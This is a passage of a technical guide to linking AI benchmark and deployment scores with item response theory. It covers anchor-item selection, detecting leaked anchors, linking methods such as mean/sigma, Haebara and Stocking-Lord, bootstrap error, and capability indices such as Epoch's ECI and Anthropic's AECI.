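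In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) reweighted benchmark questions so that the total score would rank models by helpfulness or honesty. This took about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. As few as 20 models were enough when the researchers could select them with knowledge of the answer, but nobody yet knows how to pick those 20 in advance. The target rankings came from reward models, which are programs trained to imitate people's preferences, so they were a stand-in for real use.

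### Choosing anchor items

Anchors should represent both the benchmark and deployment in content and difficulty. Moses recommends anchors with an average difficulty close to that of the tests, though their range of difficulty can be narrower. If most of the shop's live requests concern missing parcels, anchors about damaged goods may measure a difference between models that hardly matters in practice. If the benchmark contains nothing like a refund request, no set of anchors can represent both settings, and the shop is better off using its own requests as a predictor.

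The usual rule for human tests is at least 20 anchor items or 20% of the test. Evaluators of AI should start with more, because some anchors will fail. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tests for differential item functioning in ten AI benchmarks that serve as anchors for a price index. An item shows differential functioning when it is harder for one group of test takers than for another of equal ability. A comparison of models from different years flagged six of the nine anchors that had enough data. An evaluator who needs 20 sound anchors and expects to lose two thirds should start with 60.

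That paper's preferred check compared models released before a benchmark with models released after it. The check was impossible for seven of the ten anchors because they had no results for earlier models. An evaluator can avoid this problem by running several older models on each anchor as soon as it is written.

Anchor drift makes later models look more capable than they are when anchor items leak into their training data. The main protection is secrecy, so the evaluator should keep the tasks and answers out of public repositories and away from developers. The evaluator should also change the anchors regularly. If the first and second tests share one set of items and the second and third share another, the first and third are linked through the second, though each extra link in such a chain adds its own error.

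Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, used simulation to study which anchors and samples work best. Because they simulated the data, they knew the true abilities and item properties and could compare them with the estimates. They created 400 scenarios, with tests of 20 to 80 items, anchors making up 5% to 25% of each test, and 25 to 1,000 test takers per test. They ran each scenario 1,000 times, each time linking three tests in a chain. The groups taking the tests differed in the average and spread of their abilities.

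The number of test takers had a large effect. The table gives the average correlation between the true and estimated values.

| Test takers per test | Discrimination | Difficulty | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 500 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The correlations overstate how useful samples of 100 are for forecasting. The root mean square error in difficulty averaged 3.5 units with 100 test takers and 0.5 with 500, on a scale where the true difficulties had a standard deviation of 1. The estimates from 100 test takers could therefore rank items roughly correctly but still be far from the true values, and a forecast of a success rate depends on the actual distance between ability and difficulty. Weber and colleagues reject samples of 25 or 50, accept 100 for some low-stakes uses, and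 recommend at least 500 when the consequences are serious.

Guessing also lowered the average correlation for difficulty, from 0.88 when guessing was impossible to 0.76 when test takers had a 25% chance of guessing correctly. This favours anchors that require a system to produce a result rather than pick an option. Increasing the share of anchors improved the estimates of ability and discrimination, with diminishing returns.

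Weber and colleagues conclude that anchors with high discrimination strongly improve a link. The size of the effect is unclear because the figures in their text and summary table differ. When the anchors' average discrimination increases by 0.1, the correlation rises by 0.05 to 0.11 according to the text, but by 0.01 to 0.02 according to the table.

These thresholds don't transfer exactly to AI. The simulated people answered each item once, whereas a model can answer it many times. The simulated abilities were also normally distributed rather than clustered. Still, a company is unlikely to have 500 unrelated systems with deployment records. An evaluator with a few dozen systems should use the Rasch model or strong priors rather than trust separate estimates of each item's discrimination.

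### Fixed anchors in a growing set of benchmarks

*Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials of anchor items on real AI data. It addresses the difficulty of keeping scores comparable as new benchmarks appear, when running every old model on every new benchmark is impractical. Re-estimating all the items whenever a benchmark is added would also shift the scale.

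Their solution is a form of common-item linking to a calibrated pool. It uses multidimensional IRT, in which each model has several abilities and each item depends on them to different degrees. The procedure has four steps.

1. Fit the model to a first benchmark, using the answers of a set of reference models.
2. Group items with similar properties into clusters and keep the most typical item of each cluster as an anchor.
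3. When a new benchmark arrives, estimate the properties of its items while holding those of the existing anchors fixed, then choose anchors from it in the same way.
4. Give a new model only the anchors, estimate its abilities, and predict its accuracy on all the benchmarks.

Habba and colleagues tried this on two collections, one with six benchmarks and 395 models and the other with the 57 subjects of MMLU and 428 models. They added the benchmarks one at a time in random order and compared each prediction with the model's accuracy on the full benchmark. With 100 anchors per benchmark, the average error was 2 to 3 percentage points, and it did not grow as more benchmarks were added. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results was at least 0.9.

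The simpler method of averaging a model's accuracy on 100 randomly chosen questions did almost as well, with a rank correlation of 0.91 on the six benchmarks, compared with 0.94 for the fixed anchors. The anchors' advantage was larger with 25 questions (0.88 against 0.82). On MMLU, both methods reached 0.98 with 100 questions, but some MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so for those subjects the sample was the whole test.

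When the researchers chose the most discriminating items as anchors instead of a typical item from each cluster, the errors grew substantially because the chosen items came from a narrow part of the range. This qualifies the advice of Weber and colleagues. Discrimination is useful, but an evaluator should first spread the anchors over content and difficulty, then prefer the more discriminating items within each part. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give another reason for caution, finding that the highest discrimination estimates in a small sample are partly luck.

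*Growing Pains* links benchmarks only to other benchmarks. All of its data come from fixed questions under test conditions, so its error of 2 to 3 points doesn't measure how well anchors would predict refund decisions. In principle, the shop could treat a batch of its own requests as the next benchmark in the chain, but it would need reference models that had attempted those requests. On the six benchmarks, 25 reference models gave unstable results and about 100 were necessary, although 25 were enough on MMLU. The shop could run 100 models on stored requests, but testing that many on live customers would be impractical.

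### Two sources of common tasks

An evaluator can get tasks common to the benchmark and deployment by running deployment tasks in the laboratory or by running benchmark items in deployment.

To do the former, the shop would draw a random sample of last month's refund requests, restore the order records as they stood at the time, and let each candidate model decide each request. This keeps the real mix of requests, including the vague and badly written ones. Reviewers have to establish the correct decisions, and customers' personal details have to be removed. The customer's side of the exchange is also fixed, so if a candidate model asks a question that the original system did not ask, the record contains no answer. Replaying production conversations has the same limit.

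The ChatBench study instead started with benchmark questions and added users. In the main experiment, 650 online workers each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, with a bonus of ten cents per correct answer. The researchers also had each model answer every question 50 times by itself. The benchmark supplied the correct answers, and using the same questions let the researchers measure the effect of adding a user without changing the task.

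That effect varied from question to question. The correlation between a model's per-question accuracy when working alone and its users' accuracy was only about 0.45. If users had made no difference, sampling error would have left it between 0.88 and 0.94. Adding the users' unaided accuracy as a predictor raised the correlation only to between 0.55 and 0.63. Users sometimes left out part of the question, which made the model's task harder, and sometimes caught its mistakes. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone and gave free-text answers, but by less than 10 points with users.

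This is a problem for anchors, because a link depends on items keeping their relative difficulty when the setting changes. Here a question that was easy for the model alone was often not easy for a person using the model. The study covers two older models and questions the users had no personal reason to ask, so the figure of 0.45 may not hold elsewhere. Still, the result suggests evaluators should measure how difficult anchors are in use before relying on them.

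If the shop can have only one source of anchors, stored refund requests are the better choice because they at least match the target quantity in content. With both sources, it could separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of the conditions. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of benchmark items in the laboratory and 72% when paid testers bring the same items to the chat window. On refund requests, it succeeds on 65% in the laboratory and 50% live. Changing the tasks lowers the success rate by 15 points in the laboratory. Changing the conditions lowers it by 8 points on benchmark items but 15 on refund requests, so an evaluator who had studied only benchmark items in use would have underestimated the loss on refund requests.

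## Estimating the link from anchor items

Suppose the shop tested last year's models on one set of refund tasks and this year's models on another, with a few tasks in both sets. Each calibration has its own zero and unit, so the evaluator converts this year's results to last year's scale, the reference scale. The procedure has six steps.

1. Calibrate each test separately, using the same IRT model for both.
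2. Screen the anchors and remove any whose difficulty has changed between the tests.
3. Use the remaining anchors to estimate A and B in θ_ref = Aθ_new + B.
4. Convert the new items: difficulty b becomes Ab + B, and discrimination a becomes a/A.
5. Convert abilities with the same A and B, and convert test scores if anyone needs them.
6. Attach an error to each converted value.

The procedure is the same when the reference test is a sample of live requests and the new test is a benchmark. Evaluators usually alternate between steps 2 and 3, because they need a provisional link to see which anchors depart from it.

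### A link from four anchors

The simplest way to estimate A and B is the mean/sigma method. It makes the converted anchor difficulties match the reference difficulties in mean and standard deviation:

A = SD of b_ref / SD of b_new

B = mean of b_ref − A × mean of b_new

Suppose four anchors have difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2 on the new scale and −0.3, 0.9, 2.1 and 3.3 on the reference scale. The standard deviations are 1.118 and 1.342, so A is 1.2. The means are 0.5 and 1.5, so B is 1.5 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

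A model with ability 1.5 on the new scale therefore has ability 1.2 × 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.7 on the reference scale. On a reference task with discrimination 1 and difficulty 2, its chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−0.7)), or about 67%. Using the unconverted ability of 1.5 would give 38%.

New items convert the same way. An item with difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 1.5 on the new scale has difficulty 1.5 and discrimination 1.25 on the reference scale.

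The formulas also work with shared models instead of shared items, as in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, which uses the models' abilities in place of the anchor difficulties.

### Finding an anchor that has drifted

Suppose the fourth anchor task leaked into the training data of this year's models, so its new difficulty is estimated at 1 instead of 2. The standard deviation of the new difficulties falls to 0.829, so A rises to about 1.62 and B to about 1.10. The same ability of 1.5 now converts to about 3.52, and the predicted chance of success on the reference task rises from 67% to 82%.

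The leak changes the slope as well as the intercept, so the error depends on the AI model's ability. Abilities above about −0.5 on the new scale convert to values that are too high, while lower ones convert to values that are too low. The Rasch model fixes the slope, so the same leak would raise every converted ability by only 0.25. This is another reason to prefer the Rasch model when there are few anchors.

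The usual check is to plot each anchor's new difficulty on the horizontal axis and its reference difficulty on the vertical axis. Sound anchors lie close to a straight line, those that have become easier lie above it, and those that have become harder lie below it. Here the first three anchors lie on a line with a slope of 1.2, but the fourth is directly above the third, 1.2 units above the line.

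Distances from the fitted line alone can point to the wrong anchor, because the leaked anchor has pulled the line towards itself. The reference difficulties differ from the faulty line by 0.22, −0.20, −0.61 and 0.59. A rule that removed the anchor with the largest absolute difference would discard the third, which is sound. With so few anchors, it is better to leave out each one in turn and estimate the link again.

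| Anchor left out | A | B | Converted ability | Chance of success on the reference task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.62 | 1.10 | 3.52 | 82% |
| First | 2.08 | 0.71 | 3.83 | 86% |
| Second | 1.59 | 1.17 | 3.55 | 83% |
| Third | 1.83 | 1.30 | 4.05 | 89% |
| Fourth | 1.20 | 0.90 | 2.70 | 67% |

Leaving out the fourth anchor changes the result most, and it is the only omission that leaves the other three exactly on a line.

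Larger sets of anchors make the fault much easier to find. With five anchors at each of the four difficulties, a single leaked anchor at the hardest level would lie 1.11 units from the fitted line, while all the others would lie within 0.14 units. The converted ability would be 2.82, close to the correct 2.70.

*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic screen for anchor items in the Duolingo English Test, an online language exam with tens of thousands of items. The screen first drops any anchor whose estimates differ too much between repeated runs of the software. It then fits a provisional mean/sigma link, removes the 10% of anchors furthest from it, and refits the link, repeating this up to five times. Such a screen suits large item banks, where losing some sound anchors does little harm.

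Comparing the anchors with each other cannot reveal a leak that affects all of them equally. If all four had become one unit easier, their new difficulties would be −2, −1, 0 and 1. They would still lie on a perfect line with A = 1.2, but B would be 2.1 and every converted ability would be 1.2 units too high. Detecting this requires evidence from outside the anchor set. The evaluator could, for example, write fresh tasks to the same specification and give them, along with the anchors, to both recent models and models trained before the anchors existed. If the anchors are easier than the fresh tasks only for the recent models, the anchors have probably leaked.

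Another safeguard is to link each new test to several old ones through different anchors. Moses reports that between 1994 and 2016, SAT testers linked every new form to four old forms. If one link differs from the others, the testers can investigate it before releasing scores.

### Matching response curves

The mean/sigma method gives every anchor's difficulty equal weight, even when the estimate is imprecise. If nearly every model succeeds on an anchor, its estimated difficulty could be −4 in one calibration and −6 in the other. With a discrimination of 1, a model of ability 1 would have an over 99% chance of success in both cases. The predicted performance on the item is nearly the same, but the two-unit difference in difficulty still distorts A and B.

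Two other methods avoid this problem by comparing probabilities of success. Tomokichi Haebara's method, from 1980, looks for the A and B that minimise

H(A, B) = Σ_θ w(θ) × Σ_j [P_j,ref(θ) − P_j,new(θ)]²

Here P_j,ref(θ) is the chance of success on anchor j under the reference calibration, and P_j,new(θ) is the chance under the new calibration after conversion with A and B. The method squares the difference between the two for each anchor at a range of abilities, then adds up the results with weights w(θ) that are larger at the abilities of interest.

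Martha Stocking and Frederic Lord's method, from 1983, adds up the anchors first and squares afterwards:

L(A, B) = Σ_θ w(θ) × [Σ_j P_j,ref(θ) − Σ_j P_j,new(θ)]²

The Stocking-Lord criterion matches the expected total score on the anchors. If, at some ability, the probability of success has risen by 0.1 on one anchor and fallen by 0.1 on another, the Stocking-Lord sum is zero, while Haebara's is 0.02. Stocking-Lord is the natural choice when only total scores matter and small changes in individual items can cancel. Haebara's criterion fits the items one by one, so it is preferable when the evaluator wants to forecast success on particular tasks.

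Squaring gives large differences a lot of influence, so a leaked anchor can still distort either method. Jewsbury and colleagues use a robust version of Haebara's criterion in which a large difference counts roughly in proportion to its size. They also give more weight to anchors with more responses.

For the four anchors, the line that minimises the sum of the absolute vertical distances from the points has A = 1.2 and B = 0.9 exactly, even with the leaked anchor included. It passes through the three sound anchors and is unaffected by the fourth. Robust methods need most of the anchors to be sound, and they are no better than other methods when the whole set has leaked.

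Ordinary regression is a poor substitute for any of these methods because it isn't symmetric. With the leaked anchor included, regressing reference difficulties on new ones gives a slope of 1.53, while regressing in the other direction and inverting the result gives 1.71. The mean/sigma method gives 1.62 either way.

### Calibrating everything together or holding anchors fixed

Concurrent calibration does not use A and B. The evaluator puts all the responses from both tests into one table, leaving blanks where a model did not attempt an item. The software then estimates all the abilities and item properties together by maximising the likelihood. Each anchor has only one difficulty, so the two tests end up on the same scale. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index uses concurrent calibration to put results from many benchmarks on a common scale.

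Concurrent calibration makes full use of the data, but the evaluator has to repeat the whole calculation for each new test, and old results can shift each time. It can also hide drift, because it gives each anchor a single difficulty estimate, leaving no separate estimates to compare across tests. The evaluator should therefore run separate calibrations first to check the anchors.

Separate calibrations can come close to the concurrent result when there is plenty of data. Jewsbury and colleagues at Duolingo separately calibrated four consecutive quarters of the company's test, each with hundreds of thousands of test takers, then linked them and compared the results with a single calibration of all four quarters. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.998 for difficulty and 0.991 for the logarithm of discrimination. AI evaluations have far fewer test takers, so the two methods will probably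 differ more.

Fixed-anchor calibration also maximises a likelihood, but it estimates only the new items' parameters and the new models' abilities. The old scale doesn't change, so the method suits a scale that people already use. Habba and colleagues used it for a growing set of benchmarks. In their experiments with 100 anchors per benchmark, concurrent calibration ranked models no more accurately than fixed-anchor calibration, and it needed more resources with each added benchmark, while fixed-anchor calibration needed a constant amount.

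When anchor difficulties are fixed, the software cannot lower the difficulty of an anchor item that has leaked. The extra correct answers raise the ability estimates instead, and this error carries over to the difficulty estimates for the new items.

| Method | What it matches or minimises | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean/sigma | Matches the mean and SD of anchor difficulties | For a quick provisional link or a check by hand |
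| Haebara | Squared differences between anchor curves, item by item | When forecasts concern particular tasks; use the robust version if drift is likely |
| Stocking-Lord | Squared difference between expected anchor totals | When only total scores matter |
| Concurrent calibration | Negative log-likelihood of all responses | When data are scarce, anchors are sound and old results may change |
| Fixed anchors | Negative log-likelihood of new responses, with anchor properties held constant | When the reference scale must stay as it is |

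Running two or more of these methods on the same data is worthwhile. Moses describes a traditional rule in testing that a difference matters if it exceeds half the unit in which the programme reports scores. If the shop reports success rates in whole percentage points and two methods differ by 0.3 points, either method is acceptable. A difference of five points probably means that some anchors are unsound.

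### Converting a score on one test to a score on the other

Some users want a percentage on the reference test instead of an ability estimate. True-score conversion provides one. The evaluator finds the ability at which the expected score on the new test equals the observed score, then calculates the expected score on the reference test at that ability.

Suppose every item on the new test has difficulty 1 and discrimination 1.2 on the new scale. The correct link converts these to 2.1 and 1 on the reference scale. A model that scores 60% has log-odds of success of 0.41, so its ability is 2.1 + 0.41 = 2.51. If every item on the reference test has difficulty 1.5 and discrimination 1, the model's expected score there is 73%. The link with the leaked anchor would have given 85%. The same principle applies to real tests, but their items vary in difficulty, so a computer has to search for the ability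 that matches the model's score.

A perfect score has no true-score equivalent, because the expected score approaches 100% only as ability grows without limit. True-score conversion also treats the observed score as if it contained no chance error, which Moses considers inconsistent. Observed-score conversion deals with chance error by using the IRT model to predict how scores on each test would be distributed in a common population, then matching scores with the same percentile rank.

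Both conversions align scores, so neither is suited to forecasting deployment performance. If the reference items are deployment tasks, the evaluator should use the model's converted ability to calculate its chance of success on each task, accounting for the uncertainty in that ability.

### The error of a link

A and B depend on which models took the tests and which items served as anchors. Moses notes that standard errors of equating usually reflect only the sampling of test takers, with the items treated as fixed. Testing more models does not remove the variation in results due to the choice of items, which Robitzsch (2023) calls "linking error" in *Linking Error in the 2PL Model*.

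An evaluator can estimate both kinds of error with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data.

1. Draw model families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Drawing whole families allows for the similarity of related models.
2. Calibrate both tests again on the models drawn.
3. Draw anchors at random, with replacement, and estimate A and B from them.
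4. Convert the ability or score of interest and store the result.

After about 1,000 repetitions, the standard deviation of the stored results is the standard error, and the middle 95% give a 95% confidence interval. The evaluator should then run the bootstrap twice more, resampling only the models and then only the anchors, to see how much error each contributes. Suppose the models contribute a standard error of 0.15 and the anchors 0.20. If the two are independent, the total is √(0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.25. Doubling the number of anchors would reduce the total to about 0.21, while doubling the number of models would reduce it only to about 0.23.

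Four anchors are too few for a bootstrap. In the example with the leak, the third and fourth anchors have the same new difficulty, so about 7% of resamples would contain no variation in new difficulty and give no value for A. The leave-one-out results are more useful in such a case. The converted ability ranges from 2.70 to 4.05 depending on which anchor is left out, and that range is too wide for most decisions.

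Costa made the same check on the seven-system link between two versions of METR's time horizon. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes from 1.13 to 1.28, so no single system accounted for the departure from 1. His six-system link between MMLU and MMLU-Pro depends on the scale used for the scores, which resampling would not reveal. The slope was 0.98 with log-odds, which suggests that the benchmarks differ by a simple shift, but 1.31 with plain percentages and 1.98 with logarithms of the scores.

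Bayesian calibration is another way to carry the error forward. It produces many plausible sets of item properties, called posterior draws, instead of a single best estimate. Jewsbury and colleagues estimate a separate link for each of 200 draws and use it to convert the items in that draw, which keeps uncertainty about the items and the link together. This covers only estimation uncertainty for the anchors in use, so an evaluator still has to resample the anchors to find out how much a different set would change the result.

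Combining several Bayesian calibrations can also understate the error. Each calibration includes a prior, so adding up the information from four years counts the prior four times. Suppose the prior for an item's difficulty has a standard deviation of 0.5 and each year's data alone would give an error of 1. Adding up the four results gives an error of 0.22, but counting the prior only once gives the correct figure of 0.35. Jewsbury and colleagues subtract the repeated priors before combining the results. This correction matters most for small AI data sets, which need strong priors.

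When each test in a chain is linked only to the one before, four links with independent errors of 0.1 have a combined error of 0.2. Moses adds that error builds up more when new forms are frequent and groups are small. Many AI benchmarks fit this description.

### The Cambridge comparison of 69 techniques

Researchers test most new linking methods on simulated data or on one or two real examinations. Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, compared 69 techniques on 1,000 examinations from two Cambridge examination boards, each with at least 5,000 candidates. They divided every examination into two shorter forms that shared some questions, and divided the candidates into two groups. They used each technique to estimate the relation between the forms from a sample of each group, then compared the estimate with the relation they found from all the candidates'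 results on both forms.

They repeated this in 60 scenarios, which combined five sample sizes, four anchor lengths and three gaps in ability between the groups. The table shows the best technique's average error, as a percentage of the maximum mark, in each scenario where anchors made up 25% of each form. The medium gap was about 0.4 standard deviations and the large gap about 0.8.

| Candidates per form | No gap | Medium gap | Large gap |
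|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.08 | 2.55 | 2.86 |
| 100 | 1.65 | 2.07 | 2.47 |
| 500 | 0.87 | 1.18 | 1.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 1.51 |
| 2,000 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 1.40 |

With 100 candidates or fewer, the best methods were mostly a version of the Rasch model for questions worth several marks and a new method called odds-transform equating. The new method uses a smooth curve to match the two forms at zero, the average score and the maximum. With 500 or more candidates and groups that differed in ability, versions of the two-parameter model did best. With large samples and groups of equal ability, the best method was usually matching smoothed score distributions, which uses no IRT model.

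The leading techniques were often within 0.1 percentage points of each other, so the choice among them seldom mattered much. For 47 of the 69 techniques, however, another technique did better in every scenario. Concurrent calibration always beat separate calibration with the Rasch model. With the two-parameter models, Stocking-Lord always beat Haebara, and observed-score conversion was more accurate than true-score conversion. Benton and Carroll caution that different software may explain some of the small differences, and suggest the Rasch model with concurrent calibration as a good default.

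That advice also suits small sets of AI models. The two-parameter methods usually worked with 50 or 100 candidates but occasionally produced very large errors. The gap in ability between groups also matters, since successive generations of AI models can differ by much more than 0.8 standard deviations. With 2,000 candidates and the shortest anchors, a common method that matches score distributions had a median error of 0.5% for groups of equal ability and 6.5% for the large gap. The Rasch method was much less sensitive to the gap.

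The ranking is less reliable when anchors may have leaked. All the answers to the examination's anchor questions came from the same sitting, so the questions had no time to leak between uses. Stocking-Lord's advantage over Haebara may therefore not hold for AI benchmarks, especially against a robust version of Haebara. The two forms were also parts of one examination, so errors of 2% or 3% are a best case for a link between a benchmark and deployment.

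### Language models in place of shared items

All these methods require the two tests to have something in common. In 2025, a researcher at the National Board of Medical Examiners tried to use language models to create this common element. The experiment used about 220 questions from an American medical licensing examination and the answers of about 1,500 candidates.

Three OpenAI models estimated the chance that a typical test taker in each of five groups, from first-year medical students to first-year residents, would answer each question correctly. They repeated the estimates 50 times. The researcher divided the questions into two forms and, for each form, calculated the ability that best fitted each model's estimates for each group, which gave 15 abilities per form. A mean/sigma link between the two sets of abilities gave A and B. All the questions already had difficulties on one scale,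 so the correct values were A = 1 and B = 0.

The estimates of A were within 0.03 of the correct value in every condition. The estimates of B were less accurate, with an error of up to 0.11 when the average difficulty of the forms differed by 0.25. If the language models had been unable to distinguish hard questions from easy ones, the error would have been the full 0.25, so they detected only a little more than half of the difference. The middle 95% of bootstrap estimates of B spanned as much as 0.45.

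This approach would help AI evaluators because it needs no shared tasks, which could leak. But B corrects the link for differences in difficulty between the tests, and benchmarks and deployment tasks may differ by far more than 0.25. Language models would also have to predict how typical AI systems perform on each task, and the experiment asked them only about medical trainees. For now, an evaluator could use such predictions to look for anchors whose difficulty seems wrong, but should estimate the link from real responses.

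## Common scales for AI benchmarks and how well they hold

Linking tests through anchor items requires a record of every answer, but AI developers usually publish only one percentage per model and benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, builds a common scale from those percentages. It treats each benchmark as one large item and links benchmarks through the models that have taken several of them.

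### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method with this formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The formula is the two-parameter logistic model again, but it gives the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model completes rather than the model's chance of success on one item. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

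Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the slope by comparing WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

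A model that improves from an ECI of 145 to 150 should gain 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI, so the same progress looks more than twice as fast on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI separates models near 145 better, but it saturates sooner. At an ECI of 165, the formula gives 98% on ARC-AGI and 83% on WeirdML, so WeirdML still has room to measure stronger models. A shallow slope like WeirdML's is therefore not necessarily a defect. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as a measure of how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty.

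Their first version used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which filled about a fifth of the table. They estimated all the values by least squares, with a penalty on extreme values.

Epoch AI now uses Bayesian estimation to give each model a range of plausible capabilities, and publishes the mean and a 90% interval. The calculation assumes that actual scores follow a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1, around the expected score μ. The standard deviation is 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)), where σ_b is the benchmark's noise level. If σ_b is 0.1, scores typically miss the expected value by 10 percentage points when that value is 50%, by 6 points at 90% and by 2 points at 99%. Part of this noise comes from differences in testing conditions, because Epoch AI takes some scores from outside organisations that used different agent software for different models.

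The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Scores near 0% or 100% are imprecise measures of capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the difference between 50% and 51% corresponds to 0.4 ECI points, while the difference between 98% and 99%, which a few mislabelled questions could produce, corresponds to 7.

### Models that fix the scale

As in any IRT model, the formula doesn't fix the scale's zero or unit. Ho and colleagues first set them by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. Epoch AI now rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

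Epoch AI calls these two models anchors, but unlike anchor items, they only set the scale's origin and unit, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for Celsius. Choosing two other models would change the numbers on the scale but not the predicted scores. All the models tested on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks together, and errors in those shared results do change the predictions.

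The choice of the two models that fix the scale still affects how ECI scores should be interpreted. Those two models' scores have no uncertainty by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. For example, if the fit puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.0, GPT-5 at 3.0 and a third model at 2.5 on its internal scale, the third model gets an ECI of 145. If new results lower GPT-5 to 2.8 and change nothing else, the third model's ECI rises to about 147, although its performance is the same.

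*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), a smaller study, links two public collections of MMLU results, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and Stanford's HELM, through 22 models that appear in both. It estimates a single ability per subject for each of the 22, which puts models that only HELM had tested, such as Claude 3 Sonnet, on the same scale as the rest. The paper warns that this does not establish that the two testing protocols measure the same thing. If one protocol suits some model families better than others, the link will be biased, and 22 models may be too few to detect the bias.

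### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic uses a modified version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), to judge whether its progress is speeding up. Its safety policy sets a threshold for automated AI research, and one way to cross it is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress probably caused by AI doing the research.

Anthropic describes the method in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report published with that model. Anthropic combined Epoch AI's public data with its own results, giving about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. It then plotted the AECI of its best models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines, one before and one after a chosen breakpoint. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the breakpoint.

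The range is wide because few models came after each breakpoint. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) estimates growth of 15.5 points a year before a break at Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 after it. With the break at Opus 4.6, the estimates are 15.7 and 67.4. Mythos Preview came only two months after Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had announced it two months later than it did, with the same score, the 67.4 estimate would have been about half as large.

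Anthropic also refitted the index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. This is sensible because the newest model always has the fewest suitable benchmarks. Most benchmarks in the data were below Mythos Preview's level, which made its position uncertain.

Even a reliable bend in the trend would not show what caused it. Anthropic attributed the advances to human research after interviewing the staff behind them. It also pointed out that the slope leading up to a model reflects help from earlier models, so the slope cannot show how much the new model will accelerate research.

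Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives the model an AECI of 161.98, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. Claude Opus 5 scored 160.73 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 159.46. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had shifted the trend line upwards once without making it steeper, and that its other internal measures showed no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. The September values are no longer the latest, since Anthropic has released Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews that model's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

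Anthropic warns against comparing AECI values with ECI values, even though both scales put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. The benchmarks are different, and only a few models and evaluations connect the internal results with the public ones, so a model with an AECI of 162 wouldn't necessarily get an ECI of 162. A model's AECI can also change slightly between reports because Anthropic refits the entire index each time, so a fair comparison uses values from a single fit.

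The intervals also probably understate the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks, which Anthropic considers the index's greatest source of uncertainty. Anthropic obtained them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two of these subsets share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary too little. For a simple average, the spread between random 80% subsets is only half the standard error of the full set.

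### Scales based on human performance

The reference group for a scale fitted to AI models changes every few months. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) also states that IRT cannot predict performance on an item that was not in the calibration. One alternative is to use a written rubric to rate each item's demands, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it requires. An evaluator can then place a new item on the scale before any model has attempted it.

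Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, connect such ratings to human performance. Their scale has 18 dimensions, and an item's level on a dimension depends on the share p of the world's population that would succeed on it:

L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, an item that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and an item that one in a thousand can solve is at level 3. The base has a large effect at the top of the scale. One person in 100,000 can solve a level 5 item if the base is 10, but one in 243 can if the base is 3. Romero and colleagues therefore estimate the base separately for each dimension.

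Nobody has given these tests to a random sample of humanity, so the researchers used a language model to estimate worldwide success rates from public results of school tests, such as PISA and TIMSS, and of cognitive tests. They gave the model each question, the observed success rate and a description of the people who had taken the test, and told it to allow for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and language.

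In a test of the method, the language model predicted the results of a full sample from those of a subgroup. The best prompts gave small errors and mostly preserved the order of the items. This is encouraging, but generalizing from one group of pupils to all the pupils who took the same test is much easier than generalizing from pupils to all living adults. The method is weakest for expert-level skills, because a sample of a few thousand people can't show directly whether one person in 100,000 would solve a problem. Levels near the top therefore depend heavily on extrapolation.

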